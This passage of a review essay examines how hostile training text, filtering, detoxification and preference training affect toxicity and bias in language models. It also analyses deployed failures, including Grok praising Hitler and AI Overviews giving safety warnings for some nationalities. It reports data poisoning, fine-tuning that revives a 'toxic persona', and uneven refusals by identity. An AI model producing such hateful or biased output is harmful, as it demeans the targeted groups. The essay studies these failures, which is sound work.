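*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared token and document filtering on a larger range of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve biology. At every strength they tested, filtering tokens did less damage to biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered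 model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, and the largest document-filtered model with about 1/30.

Removing medical tokens even made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. The filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford offer a convincing explanation for this result, which seems to contradict the finding that models need toxic text to deal with toxicity. Medical words are unfamiliar to the filtered model, so it only has to learn to refuse when it meets unfamiliar words. But toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text. A model that has read thousands of friendly sentences containing "queers" and "welcome" can't recognise "Queers are not welcome in this town" by its vocabulary. The success with medicine is therefore weak evidence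 of how well the same filter would work against hate.

### Does the number of toxic documents matter, or their share?

As a corpus grows, a fixed number of toxic documents becomes a smaller share of it. Most of these experiments can't show whether the documents also become less harmful, because they change the number and the share together. Li and colleagues raised both by adding 4chan text to a constant amount of C4, and an ordinary filter lowers both.

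A more informative experiment by Longpre and colleagues removed the least toxic 8% of C4. This left the number of toxic documents unchanged but raised their share by about a twelfth, and the model's toxic output rose by 15.6%. Removing Wikipedia from the Pile took out only 2% of the text, hardly any of it toxic, and toxic output also rose, by 4.2%. Both results suggest that the share of toxic text matters, as one would expect if a model reproduces the proportions in its corpus.

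The evidence is somewhat inconsistent. Filtering C4 for quality increased toxic output, perhaps because it removed bland pages, but removing the highest-quality pages also increased it. The kind of harmless text that remains may therefore matter as well as the amount.

When someone deliberately plants a behaviour in a model, the number of examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that the number of planted documents required hardly changed as models and their corpora grew. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, adding clean examples to a fixed set of harmful ones can even strengthen the harmful set's effect. Ordinary hostility probably behaves differently, because other text in the corpus about the same people can counteract it. None of the pretraining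 experiments tested this by changing the hostile share of a particular group's mentions while keeping the number of mentions constant.

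## What detoxifying a trained model changes

A developer who leaves toxic text in the corpus can still use several methods to reduce the trained model's toxic output. The early methods also made models worse at handling African American English and text about minorities. Newer post-training methods change what a model writes but leave most of its internal workings unchanged. Prejudice can therefore survive in forms that the training did not cover, and a little further training can bring back malicious behaviour.

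### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic words

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four early methods on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters:

- Further training on harmless comments, in the hope that the model will forget toxic language.
- PPLM, short for "plug and play language models", in which a toxicity classifier reads the model's activations as it writes and adjusts them to make toxic text less likely.
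- GeDi, which combines the model's probability for each next word with the judgement of a second, smaller model trained on labelled comments.
- Output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

Only the first method changes the model's weights. The others act while the model generates text, so whatever it learned from the corpus remains if the developer switches them off.

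PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing identity mentions such as "gay" or "Muslim". This means the probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell, as a geometric average, to about 48% of its former value in the first case and 23% in the second. Some of this loss is unrelated to toxicity, because the classifier was trained on website comments and the test used tweets. The two sets of tweets also came from different sources. The comparison with African American English is better controlled, because those tweets were paired with versions of the same message in white-aligned English. Perplexity rose more for the minority dialect in that comparison too.

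Stronger detoxification widened the gap. GeDi has a strength setting, ω, and chooses words according to

new probability of a word ∝ old probability × cω

where c is the second model's estimate that the text will be harmless if it continues with that word, and ω is an exponent. Suppose that c is 0.9 for an ordinary word and 0.3 for "gay". With ω at 1, "gay" becomes three times less likely relative to the ordinary word. With ω at 5, it becomes 243 times less likely. A modest bias in the classifier can thus turn into a near-ban. Without GeDi, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting that Xu and colleagues plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. For their main comparison they set ω to 0.3, because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

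Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original. The detoxified models' continuations were less toxic but strayed from the topic more often, especially after prompts in African American English. When judging which continuation stayed on topic better, raters chose GeDi's only half as often for those prompts as for prompts in white-aligned English. The comparison used 50 prompts per dialect, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Xu and colleagues blame the difference on biased toxicity labels, which also cause filters to flag too much text.

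### When people check the scores

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar drawbacks in a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters, and asked people whether the automatic scores were right. They combined PPLM, output filtering and retraining on a filtered version of C4. The filter removed every document that scored above 0.05 on Perspective API, which left only 22% of the documents.

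| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Retraining on filtered text | 41% | 17% |
| Output filtering, up to four drafts | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

*Share of RealToxicityPrompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, according to Perspective API.*

Human raters agreed that the methods made the model less toxic. After strong detoxification, however, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. This would be expected if detoxification removes real abuse more effectively than it removes the tool's false alarms. For the model retrained on filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would therefore have largely meant making the model mention gay people less.

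The raters' judgements also cast doubt on an apparent difference between dialects. Before detoxification, 72% of prompts in African American English led to at least one continuation that Perspective API classified as toxic, against 59% of prompts in white-aligned English. The raters gave the two sets of continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, too few to rule out a small difference.

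The retrained models became worse at predicting all kinds of text, but the loss was greater for text about actresses than about actors, and for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English. Output filtering seemed to avoid this problem. It raised the loss per token by between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group tested. However, Welbl and colleagues prove that this kind of measurement can hide severe bias. If a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

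−ln(ε) / n

If a filter rejects 99 of every 100 drafts that mention women, the loss on a 100-token text that mentions them rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, per token, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. The model would almost never write about women, yet its perplexity on text about them would be nearly normal. A small rise in perplexity therefore doesn't show that a group is unaffected, although a large rise, such as the one Xu and colleagues found, is evidence of harm.

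### What preference training leaves in place

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which worked well on Li and colleagues' model whose training data included 4chan text, changes the model's weights, unlike PPLM or GeDi. It could therefore in principle erase what the model learned from toxic text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined whether it does in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using the same size of GPT-2 as Xu and colleagues.

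They first looked for the parts of the model that promote toxic words. Much of a transformer consists of layers that add up a large number of stored vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is part of the model's weights and makes certain words more likely. Each m depends on the text so far and determines how strongly its vector counts. GPT-2 medium has about 98,000 such vectors. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then picked the 128 vectors closest to the classifier's direction. Some made swearwords more likely, and others did the same for words such as "idiots" and "losers". Subtracting just one of these vectors from the final activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on a set of especially provocative prompts.

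Lee and colleagues then applied DPO, using pairs of ordinary and deliberately toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen only from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic vectors had hardly changed, but many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had together shifted the activations so that the prompts triggered those vectors less strongly. They could restore the original level of toxicity with a small edit to the weights and no further training. They suspect that the learned material survives because DPO penalises a model for departing far from its starting point.

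Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found this account incomplete in a 2024 follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they changed only the strengths, m, of the 256 most toxic vectors, setting them to their values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 16.5% in Mistral 7B, but only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts spread across the network. Slightly more than half of the vectors contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the others contributed more, so the improvement was the difference between two large opposing effects.

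The stored vectors were almost unchanged in all four models, which supports Lee and colleagues' main point. But if so little of the effect depends on the most toxic vectors, a developer probably can't make a model safe by finding and deleting only those. Both studies also checked DPO's side effects only on Wikipedia text, so they don't show whether it does less harm than the early methods to a model's handling of dialects and identity mentions.

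### Prejudice that dialect triggers

Post-training may also improve what a model says about a group without improving how it judges the group's members. In a "matched guise" experiment in linguistics, people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to text and tested 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers inserted tweets into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts did not mention race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up".

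They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, as well as 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. For the translated pairs, the basic measure is

association = average of ln [P(adjective after the African American English tweet) / P(adjective after the standard one)]

An association of 0.69 would mean that the adjective is typically twice as likely after the tweet in African American English. The adjectives came from surveys of American racial stereotypes, the first of which was conducted in 1933. Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' covert stereotypes, which dialect alone triggers, with the overt ones that appear when a prompt mentions African Americans. The covert stereotypes most resembled the 1933 survey answers and were even more negative.

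To study the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. The table shows the favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the five adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, when the prompt mentions African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, when the prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes improved a great deal, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues correctly write that human feedback widens the gap between the two, but the gap widened only because the overt stereotypes improved. The comparison also rests on one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback. Larger models predicted African American English better and showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but more covert prejudice.

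Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. Given only a tweet by a defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. No court or employer would decide from one tweet, so these figures show the direction of the bias but not how much it would affect a real case. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not fully explain the results.

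Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove overt racism because they know to look for it, whereas common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat two dialects equally. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence from DPO that training mostly changes behaviour on the kind of text it covers. Hofmann and colleagues did not trace the stereotypes to particular training documents, but they mention online parodies of African American English as one likely source.

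### Dialect tests on later models

Later studies have confirmed the covert bias in newer models, but their results on overt bias are mixed. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same technique and found unfavourable overt stereotypes about African Americans in every model it tested, so the improvement in overt stereotypes from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 does not extend to all models.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave standard English higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. The gap, measured in standard deviations of the difference between paired scores, was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness in all three models,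 but below 0.2 for determination. The largest gaps were therefore in traits closely related to language, where the scores may partly reflect how standard the writing is. Such scores would still disadvantage a job applicant, though this is different from rating the writer as lazy.

Showing the two tweets side by side generally made the gaps larger, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3, though the increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. The larger gaps matter when an employer uses a model to rank applicants, because ranking involves comparing them.

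Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating each tweet's dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues measured overt prejudice by mentioning African Americans without any dialect text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled tweets written in the dialect. A model could describe African Americans favourably in general and still judge a tweet labelled as African American English unfavourably.

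Training aimed directly at the problem helped only partly. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. This narrowed the gap between the versions for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but in side-by-side comparisons it narrowed the gap for four traits and widened it for eight.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of a user's dialect and stated identity on two models from 2025, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models had to complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences. In some versions the user wrote "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" or the equivalent for a white or Singaporean man. In others the user gave no biography but phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused.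 Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white.

By Haq and Saldías's counts, Gemma gave about 630 evasive answers to the user who said he was Black, 116 to the one who wrote in African American English, and 95 to the one who wrote in standard English without a biography. Leaving out the biography therefore accounts for the drop. African American English brought no further reduction, though Singaporean English did, with only 16 evasive answers. This is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. Most of these answers were not safety refusals either. Of 1,743 failures to complete a sentence, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the rest included requests for the full prompt, a reasonable reaction to half a sentence. It is still worrying that a stated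 Black identity caused more of these failures than a stated white one.

The dialect prompts also led to slightly more negative text about the subject of the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference from the white user was 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singaporean English. Each dialect was represented by a single invented instruction, so the results are hard to generalise to real speakers. Neither Haq and Saldías nor Kondapally and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training. Their results show that bias remains in finished models, but not whether post-training reduced it, increased it or left it unchanged.

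### A toxic persona that further training can revive

If toxic material stays in a model after post-training, later training might bring it out again. Researchers had already noticed something similar in early 2025, when a chatbot fine-tuned to write insecure computer code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this "emergent misalignment". Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, reproduced it in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects. They looked for the cause as follows:

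1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for a sample of its pretraining data. This is a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, here 2.1 million.
2. They compared how active each feature was before and after the harmful fine-tuning, using 44 test prompts such as a request for quick ways to make money.
3. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o towards each in turn.
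4. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled whether the model gave malicious answers.

The team called the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their malicious answers. When they searched public collections of web pages and chats, the feature responded most to toxic speech by morally dubious characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or fan fiction.

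Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens the features that represent a malicious character, because such a character would plausibly give bad advice, and the model then picks up the character's other habits. One such feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still passed the test for malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared at a higher share of bad examples, somewhere between 25% and 75% depending on the subject.

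Very little training brought malicious answers close to zero. After 35 steps with four examples of secure code each, or about 140 examples, they had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) The same amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the original problem came from code. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

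These experiments tested malicious behaviour in general. The eight categories of test prompt include dangerous activities and the pursuit of power but not hostility towards particular groups, so the study doesn't show that a model fine-tuned on bad advice would start insulting minorities. However, it found that brief training can reverse a model's behaviour in either direction, which is hard to explain if post-training had erased the malicious characters.

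### Which documents taught the persona

The OpenAI study can't establish that deleting pages with villainous dialogue would have prevented the problem. The public web pages used to interpret the feature were not the autoencoder's training data. More fundamentally, a page can activate a feature that the model learned from other text, just as a model that learned about insults from forum posts will also recognise them in a novel it has never seen.

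In a more systematic search, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They then ranked a million web pages, drawn equally from 24 topics in the corpus behind Olmo 3, by how strongly each page activated the features. The highest-ranking pages were mainly blogs, political opinion pieces and descriptions of fictional villains. They also included first-person accounts of abuse, so a filter built on such a feature would delete some victims' testimony.

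The makers of the four models have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included these pages. As a further test, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on some of the highest-ranking pages, rearranged as answers to questions. If the pages caused the harmful behaviour, this should have made the models show it, but it mostly made them incoherent. At worst, 4.6% of Gemma 3's answers were malicious, and 32% were incoherent. A language model also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. But after training on these, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were malicious and less than 10% were incoherent. After training on questions and answers inspired by random pages, 4.0% were malicious.

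Both the content of the pages and the form it takes in the training data therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. They suggest that fine-tuning may connect the assistant's role to a character the model has already learned, in which case a few artificial examples could have an effect that a thousand web pages can't. Finding out where that character came from would require pretraining a model with and without the suspected pages, which would take more compute than they had.

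## Failures seen in deployed systems

Vetter and colleagues could inspect the models they studied, but when a commercial product disadvantages or insults a group, outsiders usually have only the prompt, the answer and the company's statements. Commercial products have given different answers about different nationalities in response to ordinary prompts, and in 2025 one chatbot publicly praised Hitler. Nobody outside the companies can say how much hostile pretraining text contributed to any of these failures, because a product's answer has at least three other possible causes.

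### Four possible causes

Pretraining and post-training shape the model itself. The other two causes take effect when the model answers. Many products search the web and give the model the pages they find along with the user's message. The company that runs the product, called the operator, also adds instructions and safety rules, which users often can't see.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
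|---|---|
| Retrieved web pages | The same prompt with search switched off, or with neutral pages in place of the retrieved ones |
| Operator's instructions and rules | The same model without them, or other models with them |
| Post-training | The base model and the finished assistant on the same prompts |
| Pretraining text | Two models, one pretrained with the suspected text and one without |

Outsiders can sometimes make the first comparison. They can make the second if the company also sells access to the bare model, and the third if it has released the base model. The fourth is usually too expensive. Timing also helps identify the cause, because no company can repeat pretraining overnight. If a product's behaviour changes within hours and the model is the same, the cause is probably the instructions or the retrieved text.

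The causes can also depend on one another. Suppose a product gives hostile answers to 30% of a set of prompts, but to only 2% if either search is switched off or one particular instruction is removed. Most of the hostile answers then require both the search and the instruction, so the company could truthfully blame either.

A case from July 2026 offers a rough version of the search test. Users had compared Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, for the questions "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?" The answers differed in style, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Google replied that the summary was drawing on particular web pages for that search, and that its chatbot Gemini did not answer that way when asked directly. The contrast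 with Gemini supports Google's explanation, but the chatbot may also have different instructions from the search summaries, so search may not be the only difference. The retrieved pages also don't determine which of their claims the model repeats.

### Google's advice about being alone with someone

In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that AI Overviews responded to "I'm alone with a …" very differently depending on the group named. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, repeated the searches. For "an African", the summary advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe place and call emergency services. It added that being alone with another person is a concern only for someone who feels threatened. "An Indian" produced a similar warning. Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*,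 reports that the summary for a Briton suggested offering tea and remarking on the weather.

On 23 August a French comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, posted a video of the same experiment in French. In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, Saliou (2026) gives the wording of the answers. The answer about an Italian recommended enjoying the Italian charm, but also trusting one's intuition if one felt unsafe. The answer about an Algerian gave police phone numbers by its second sentence. Both answers mentioned safety, but the one about an Algerian put it first and made it sound more urgent.

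The pattern had exceptions. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that HuffPost searched for "a Haitian" and got the reply that nationality makes no difference. Google publicly agreed on 20 August that the results "are not what they should be", and said that they varied with the exact search and were not specific to any one group. By 26 August HuffPost could no longer reproduce them.

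Google gave a more specific explanation to Futurism, the site that published Tangermann and Christian's report, saying that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. Drecksler adds that the searches about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted the company, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced the warning.

The Virginia Beach result supports Google's explanation, since no well-known prejudice portrays that city's residents as dangerous. A crude rule that reacts to "alone with" would explain it, but the search about the Briton also contained "alone", so such a rule can't explain the difference between groups. The model may have learned to associate Africans and Algerians with danger. Or the system may have fallen back on standard safety advice when it found no light-hearted pages like the many on the web about British tea and Italian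 charm. The problem would then be a shortage of friendly text rather than an excess of hostile text. This second explanation fits Virginia Beach but not India, because the web has many friendly pages about Indians.

Searches about fifty or so obscure towns and a few invented nationalities would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. If these had triggered the warning as often as "an African" did, the warning could be explained without prejudice. Repeating the searches with the same model but without retrieved pages would have shown whether the pages contributed. Outsiders can no longer run either test on the August version, and the cause remains unknown.

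Google's way of repairing such failures makes them harder to study. After earlier embarrassments, Google explained in *AI Overviews* that it makes updates covering broad sets of queries instead of fixing them one by one. A neutral answer after such an update may mean that the model no longer makes the association, or only that the system handles this form of question more cautiously. Hajdari reports that the later replies were generic or asked for more context, which fits the second explanation better.

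### The same test on three chatbots

Saliou, writing for the French technology site Next, extended the comedian's test to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities she tried and disfavoured several African ones. They also presented "gitans", a French word close to "gypsies", as dangerous. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, repeated the test with several models and origins for another French site, Numerama.

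The prompts differed between chatbots. Only Gemini responded to the bare statement, and Hajdari notes that ChatGPT and Claude needed a direct question to produce a comparable answer. A direct question about a group may invite a judgement, so the test can't be used to rank the three.

The three companies each write their own instructions and do their own post-training, so a prejudice that all three products share probably comes from something else they have in common. Web text in the training data is the obvious candidate, but the chatbots may also have searched the same web while answering, and the companies' post-training methods are similar. Hajdari describes the test without mentioning whether search was on. Saliou attributes the result for "gitans" to the prevalence of anti-Roma racism. That is surely where the prejudice originates, but the prejudice could have reached the answers through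 pretraining, retrieval or both.

The choice of word may also have mattered. If hostile writers prefer "gitans" and neutral ones prefer "Roms", a model may well respond worse to questions that use "gitans". Asking the same questions with each word would test this in a few minutes.

Hajdari also does not report the number of attempts, and results from only a few can mislead. Suppose a chatbot added a police number to a random half of its answers, regardless of nationality. Someone who asked once about an Italian and once about an Algerian would have a 25% chance of getting the number only for the Algerian. If ten people each tried one such pair, the chance that at least one of them saw this would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, and that person would be the most likely to post a screenshot. Several newsrooms repeated the experiment in two languages, so chance probably does not explain the whole pattern,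 but it could explain single results, such as the harmless answer about a Haitian.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of his social network X. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

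That evening xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). The deletions make it hard to tell how many such posts there were or what share of Grok's replies they made up.

xAI apologised at the end of the week and gave a fairly detailed explanation. Late on 7 July an update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought back a set of "deprecated instructions", in the words of the statement that The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* quotes. For 16 hours, the old code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. The company said that the root cause was independent of the underlying language model.

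The posts appeared within a day of the update, which supports xAI's explanation. That explanation combines two of the four causes, the operator's instructions and text that the model read while answering. The end of the posts doesn't show which cause was decisive, because xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and added the check for hate speech, and any of these changes could have been enough to stop them.

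The claim that the cause was independent of the model is true only in a narrow sense. The update may well have triggered the posts without any retraining, but an instruction or a user's post can prompt a model to praise Hitler only if the model has already learned how to write such praise. The OpenAI experiments with GPT-4o suggest that a model may acquire malicious characters in pretraining and keep them after post-training. Giving the same instructions and X posts to other companies' models would show how much depended on Grok's own training. If most of them refused to write similar posts, Grok's model would be part of the cause.

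Musk at first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 13 July he complained that the internet contains far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing nonsense (post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). This complaint is about the balance of available text and does not explain why Grok praised Hitler.

An earlier Grok failure is easier to attribute. In May 2025 the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that white people face deliberate extermination, in conversations about other subjects. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee* reports that the company attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. That explanation fits, because an instruction would make one topic turn up in unrelated conversations, whereas a topic learned from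 rare web pages should mostly appear in conversations about related subjects. xAI blamed the same change when Grok later expressed doubt that six million Jews had been murdered. This is less convincing without further evidence, because Holocaust denial also appears in web text and Grok was answering a question about the subject.

### Audits that compare groups systematically

In *From Myth to Model* (*American Psychologist*, 2026), Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead tested GPT-4 Turbo for stereotypes about Jews by asking about Jews and non-Jews in the same way. They had the model list 126 typically Jewish and 126 non-Jewish American names and write a 100-word biography for each, with good and bad traits, an occupation and a place of residence. They then removed the names and all references to religion, and asked a different model to rate the characters.

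*AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that a model rated characters with Jewish names as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive than other characters, and as less warm, friendly and community-minded. When asked for fictional characters with similar traits, the model picked Hannibal Lecter and Sherlock Holmes for the Jewish profiles, and Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson for the others. The researchers also used DeepSeek and Mistral models.

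The method can find prejudice that a toxicity score would miss, because the biographies don't have to contain insults. But it varies more than religion. Jeffay's examples contrast Ethan Katz and Gabriel Horowitz with Tyler Johnson and Kyle White, names that may also suggest different social classes. The biographies also kept the characters' occupations. If the first model made more of the Jewish characters lawyers, the second may have rated them as cold because of what it associates with lawyers. Making more of them lawyers would still be a stereotype, but the low warmth ratings would not necessarily reflect a stereotype about Jews. A comparison with names from another prosperous minority would help separate these explanations.

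Gutman and Gilead write that models "may have" encoded such cultural templates from human text, as quoted in Jewish News' *AI chatbots found to mirror antisemitic stereotypes, Israeli study warns*. Retrieval is an unlikely source for invented biographies, but separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training would require testing the base models. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old.

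Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, tested 23 newer models from ten developers. Each prompt asked for a short story in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview, and fixed one characteristic of the main character. There were 79 possible characteristics, so each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, or about 650,000 stories in all. Other models then extracted whatever else each story revealed about the character. The researchers measured associations as

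lift = P(second characteristic, given the first) / P(second characteristic in all stories)

If 4% of all characters worked in finance but 12% of the Jewish ones did, the lift would be 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the UK then judged which of these reinforced harmful stereotypes.

Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones. Twelve of the 23 models gave Jewish characters jobs in finance disproportionately often, which suggests that part of Gutman and Gilead's finding holds for newer models. Larger and more capable models did no better. Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias, so choosing an unprejudiced answer from a list is evidently much easier than writing hundreds of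 stories without such associations.

A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues think shared pretraining data and similar post-training are the likely origin, but they make no causal claim. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Since the same model wrote all the stories, this suggests that its training data differed between languages, though its post-training may also have been uneven across them.

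Instructions that forbade stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but instructions that asked for diverse and inclusive characters did not. An operator can therefore partly suppress a stereotype without knowing where it came from.

The audit covers many languages, but its 79 characteristics are spread over 19 categories, including age, income and employment, which leaves little room for individual nationalities or small minorities. The panel was British and about 90% white, so it may have overlooked stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

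### Ordinary questions that benchmarks leave out

Reported incidents can't be used to estimate failure rates, as audits can, because people share answers that are shocking and nobody counts the unremarkable ones. A tally of press reports would also be a poor way to compare companies, because Grok posts its replies in public, whereas a similar reply in a private chat might never reach a journalist.

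They do, however, show a kind of failure that the standard tests are poorly designed to find. "I'm alone with an Algerian" is not a provocative prompt, and advice to call the police if one feels unsafe contains no insult, so a toxicity classifier that scores only the answer has nothing to flag. For a frightened user, the answer might even be a good one. The prejudice is visible only when the answer is compared with the one about an Italian. Tests such as RealToxicityPrompts, which score each continuation separately, would be unlikely to reveal it.

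xAI blamed the Grok failure on the operator's instructions and on strangers' posts that the product read. Tests of the model alone include neither. To catch such failures, a developer would have to test the complete product again after each change to its instructions, even when the model stays the same.

A better test for the first kind of failure could insert every group into sentences that users really type. With the 1,266 groups from Dutta and colleagues, 20 answers per group would give about 25,000 answers per sentence. That is too few to detect rare insults, but enough to notice if a product recommends tea for one nationality and the police for another. If an auditor also saved the retrieved pages with each answer and ran the same prompts with search switched off, they would still have evidence about the cause after the company changed the product.
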